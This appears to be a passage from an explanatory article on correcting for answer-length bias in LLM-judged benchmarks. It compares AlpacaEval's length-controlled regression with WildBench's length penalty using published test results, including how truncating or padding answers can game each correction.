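P(m beats b) = σ(θ_m − θ_b + φ · tanh(d / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x)

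Here m is the tested model, b is the baseline, and σ is the logistic function. The sum in the brackets has three parts:

- θ_m − θ_b is the difference in general strength between the two models.
- φ · tanh(d / s) is the effect of length. The difference in length between the two answers is d, and s is the standard deviation of that difference across the instructions. The coefficient φ shows how strongly, and in which direction, length goes with winning.
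- (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x allows for the difficulty of instruction x, since a baseline may be much better at coding, say, than at other tasks.

The tanh function makes the effect of length level off. It equals 0.76 at one standard deviation, 0.96 at two and 0.995 at three, so the first few hundred extra words have a much larger effect than the next few hundred.

To get the length-controlled (LC) win rate, Dubois and colleagues keep the fitted values but set d to zero, which removes the length term:

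LC win rate = 100 × average over x of σ(θ_m − θ_b + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x)

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of winning on some instruction, its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, φ is 0.8, and the difficulty term is zero. A 60% chance corresponds to log-odds of ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405. The length term contributes 0.8 × 0.762 = 0.609. Without it, the log-odds are −0.204, which is a chance of about 45%. If the regression is right about the effect of length, the model was favored only because its answer was longer.

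The same correction affects a clear win much less, and a 95% chance would fall only to 91%. The regression resembles the penalty, which changes narrow wins but not decisive ones, except that the regression has no sharp boundary between the two.

Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulty values γ_x once, from all the models on the leaderboard, and then fit the other coefficients for each model separately, so adding a model doesn't change the scores of the others. The length coefficient φ therefore differs from model to model, even though the judge is the same, whereas the style control on Chatbot Arena uses one length coefficient for all models. A separate φ can capture the effect of anything that correlates with length in one model's answers, including useful detail.

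### Tests of the regression in 2024

Dubois and colleagues asked several models to answer as concisely as possible, in their usual way, or in as much detail as possible. A metric that is hard to game should give similar scores each time. These are the results for four of the models, in percent:

| Model | Win rate | Concise | Usual | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Ordinary | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
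| GPT-4 Turbo | Length-controlled | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Ordinary | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Length-controlled | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | Ordinary | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| Claude 2.1 | Length-controlled | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Ordinary | 7.4 | 9.2 | 12.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Length-controlled | 15.8 | 19.3 | 22.0 |

The correction shrank GPT-4 Turbo's range from 41 points to 10 and nearly eliminated Mixtral's. It had less effect on Claude 2.1, which still gained 12 points by going from concise to detailed answers, compared with 15 before. GPT-3.5 Turbo's range grew from 5.4 points to 6.2, although it shrank relative to the model's score. Some of the remaining difference may be fair, because a very concise answer can leave out something the user needs.

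Length control also raised the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. A bootstrap test, which repeats the calculation on resampled data, gave p = 0.07, so the improvement falls just short of the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

In Lin and colleagues' comparison, however, length control lowered AlpacaEval's Spearman correlation. The two results don't contradict each other, because some of the models in that comparison were newer, and correcting better for length on AlpacaEval's simple instructions doesn't necessarily bring its ranking closer to human votes on hard requests.

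Changes of rank also affect the correlation much more among 14 models. Swapping two neighbors in a perfect ranking lowers it by 0.0044, about 20 times as much as among 38 models. In the published scores, two models account for nearly all of the drop in correlation, and the other changes almost cancel out. Llama-3-8B fell from 6th, where human voters also put it, to 9th because three models overtook it, though its own score hardly changed. Qwen1.5-72B rose from 4th to 3rd, although voters put it 7th.

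### Gaming the correction

Correcting for length can create a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The resulting set of answers had an ordinary win rate of 3.7% but a length-controlled win rate of 25.9%.

The regression went wrong because the very short answers nearly always lost and the full-length ones nearly always won. It therefore attributed the losses to length and predicted a much better result at equal length. Dubois and colleagues reduced this error by adding regularization, which pulls φ toward zero unless the data strongly support a larger value. The model's score fell to 12.2%, still more than three times its ordinary win rate. They report that regularization did not noticeably change the scores of models whose answers had not been manipulated.

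"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" compares the regression with two simpler corrections. The length-normalized win rate divides the ordinary win rate by a function of the average difference in length between the model's answers and the baseline's. The length-balanced win rate averages the model's win rate on answers longer than the baseline's with its win rate on shorter ones.

| Metric | Variation with requested length | Spearman correlation with Arena | Points gained by truncation |
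|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary win rate | 26% | 0.94 | 0 |
| Length-controlled | 10% | 0.98 | 8.5 |
| Length-normalized | 15% | 0.96 | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 15% | 0.95 | 40.8 |

The regression has the best figures in the first two columns, but the length-normalized win rate is harder to game by truncation. The length-balanced win rate is very easy to game this way, probably because a few good, slightly longer answers can win almost all their comparisons, which count for half of the average.

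The main text of the WildBench paper contains no such test of the penalty. This trick should gain little under the penalty, because an answer of a few characters would usually be much worse than the baseline's, and the penalty doesn't change heavy losses. Shortening answers just enough to lose narrowly would work better, since the penalty turns those losses into ties.

The regression may also fail to correct for heavy padding. Suppose a developer pads every answer until it is at least three standard deviations longer than the baseline's. Then tanh(d / s) is close to 1 for every instruction, so the length term is effectively constant and can't be separated from the model's strength, θ_m. Because regularization holds φ down, much of the padding's effect could be absorbed into θ_m, and so into the length-controlled score. This follows from the formula, but Dubois and colleagues don't report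 a test of it.

### The two methods side by side

| | WildBench's penalty | AlpacaEval's regression |
|---|---|---|
| Works on | One verdict at a time | A whole dataset of verdicts |
| Effect of length | A step at K characters | A smooth curve that levels off |
| Verdicts affected | Slight wins and losses only | All verdicts |
| Measure of length | Fixed number of characters | Difference in standard deviations |
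| Strength of the correction | A person chooses K | The data determine φ |
| Direction | Only against longer winners | Against longer or shorter answers, depending on φ |
| Result | More ties | Estimated win rate at equal length |

The penalty's main advantage is that anyone with a verdict and two character counts can check what it did. Checking a length-controlled win rate requires the full set of verdicts, the difficulty values and the fitting code. The penalty also works equally well on 20 tasks or 1,000, whereas the regression's estimate of φ would be very unreliable with only 20.

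In return, the regression can correct for a judge's length bias in either direction. Some judges slightly prefer shorter answers, as Claude Sonnet 4 did in one of Soumik's tests. The penalty would make that bias worse by taking slight wins away from longer answers. The regression would instead fit a negative φ. If φ were −0.8 in the earlier example, the model's chance of winning at equal length would rise from 60% to about 73%.

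Regression control is flexible, but it assumes that the effect of length roughly follows the tanh curve and that φ reflects the judge's preference for length itself, not for better content in longer answers. Arena's style control has the same difficulty separating the two. The estimate is also harder to check when nearly all of a model's answers are longer than the baseline's, because few comparisons are at equal length.

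The penalty instead assumes that a slight win by a much longer answer is worth no more than a tie. Some evidence supports singling out narrow verdicts. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, Kargi and Salinas (2026) had eight language models score pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. Where both the judge and the human voter picked a winner, they agreed only 53% of the time when the judge's scores were close, but 85% of the time when the scores differed by more than four points. When the scores were nearly tied, every judge favored the longer answer, with rates ranging from 55% to 81% across the eight judges.

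Yet Kargi and Salinas argue against turning narrow wins into ties, because a small but consistent preference still helps rank two strong models. They instead count each win as a probability that grows with the gap in scores, which cut the average error in the models' ratings from 45.9 to 17.9 points but hardly changed their order. WildBench already does something similar by giving a slight win half the reward of a heavy one. The penalty discards that half point for some longer answers, while the regression keeps the information from every verdict.

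Both methods can remove credit for useful detail. The penalty can cancel a deserved slight win, and the regression can lower a model's whole score if its more detailed answers tend to be its better ones. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that comparing models as if their answers were equally long is a simplifying assumption. Equal length may not be a sensible goal on a task with a required length, such as WildBench's 1,200-word essay.

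Pressure for brevity during training can easily reduce quality. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained two chatbots by reinforcement learning and compared ways of making their output about 30% shorter. Two existing methods, which mix length into the reward for quality, kept 68% to 76% of the improvement from training without length control. Their own method kept 98% to 102%. It gives a bonus for brevity only to answers that already score above average, so length can never make a good answer count as a bad one.

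WildBench's penalty follows a similar principle for single verdicts, since it can turn a slight win into a tie but not into a loss. The regression can move a model's win rate from above 50% to below it, as in the worked example. But a rule that works well in training may not measure quality more accurately.

### Why SimPO does well on one benchmark and not the other

AlpacaEval and WildBench rank Llama-3-8B-SimPO and Llama-3-70B in opposite order. In 2024, Llama-3-8B-SimPO, which was trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, had a length-controlled win rate of 44.7% on AlpacaEval, compared with 34.4% for Llama-3-70B, which has almost nine times as many parameters. On WildBench, Llama-3-70B led by 21 to 14.

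WildBench's length penalty can't explain the result, because the WildBench scores don't include it. AlpacaEval's regression explains little of it, because SimPO already led by 40.5% to 33.2% in the ordinary win rate, and length control widened the gap from 7.3 points to 10.3.

Lin and colleagues blame AlpacaEval's choice of tasks and the prompt it gives the judge. More than half of AlpacaEval's tasks ask for information, while only 6% involve coding and 3% mathematics. On WildBench, SimPO did about as well as Llama-3-70B on information-seeking and creative tasks but worse overall. The choice of tasks can therefore explain why Llama-3-70B loses its lead on AlpacaEval, but it doesn't fully explain why SimPO is ten points ahead there. The judge's prompt may account for the rest, but they did not test its effect separately.

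The larger model also scored higher on Arena-Hard, 41.1 to 33.8. Lin and colleagues list no Chatbot Arena rating for SimPO, so their human data can't show which benchmark was right. Either way, the case provides little evidence about which of the two corrections is better.

### Length control in 2026

Regression has spread beyond AlpacaEval, for instance to the style control that LMSYS introduced for Chatbot Arena. SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena* reports that Arena-Hard-v2, which has 500 hard prompts and 250 creative writing prompts, also has a built-in style control option that accounts for answer length.

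*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, September 2026) shows that the choice of length correction can change the result. Ayyagari tested whether language models used as judges would confirm 15 expected orderings, such as a newer model beating an older one. Six of these orderings concerned AlpacaEval, and Ayyagari checked them with three judges and two length corrections. One correction keeps only the instructions on which a model's answer is within 25% of the baseline's length. The other fits a logistic regression for each model and evaluates it at zero length difference.

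Three of the six results were the same with either correction. In one of them, all three judges preferred Qwen3-Next-80B to the larger Qwen3-235B, contrary to expectation. Length bias was an obvious possible explanation because Qwen3-Next-80B wrote longer answers, but Qwen3-Next-80B still won with either correction.

Other results were less stable. Before any correction, all three judges preferred Qwen3-235B to Claude Opus 4.5, whose answers were 43% shorter, averaging 1,471 characters against 2,577. After correction, the winner depended on the judge and the method, and two judges preferred Claude on the length-matched instructions. However, length matching discards many comparisons in a case like this, because the baseline's answers average about 2,050 characters and the typical answer from either model falls outside the 25% band. The remaining instructions may also differ between the two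 models.

When two models are close, the choice of length correction alone can change which one ranks higher, as it did for one judge comparing Gemini 2.5 Flash with the cheaper Flash-Lite. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked Flash-Lite higher on the length-matched instructions, but the regression put Flash ahead by 86.3% to 85.4%.

None of these studies compares WildBench's penalty with a regression on the same verdicts. Dubois and colleagues tested regression against length normalization and length balancing, and Ayyagari tested it against length matching. Lin and colleagues compared WildBench with length-controlled AlpacaEval, but the two benchmarks differ in tasks, prompts and baselines as well as length corrections. A direct comparison would need no new judging, because both methods can start from the same saved verdicts and answer lengths.
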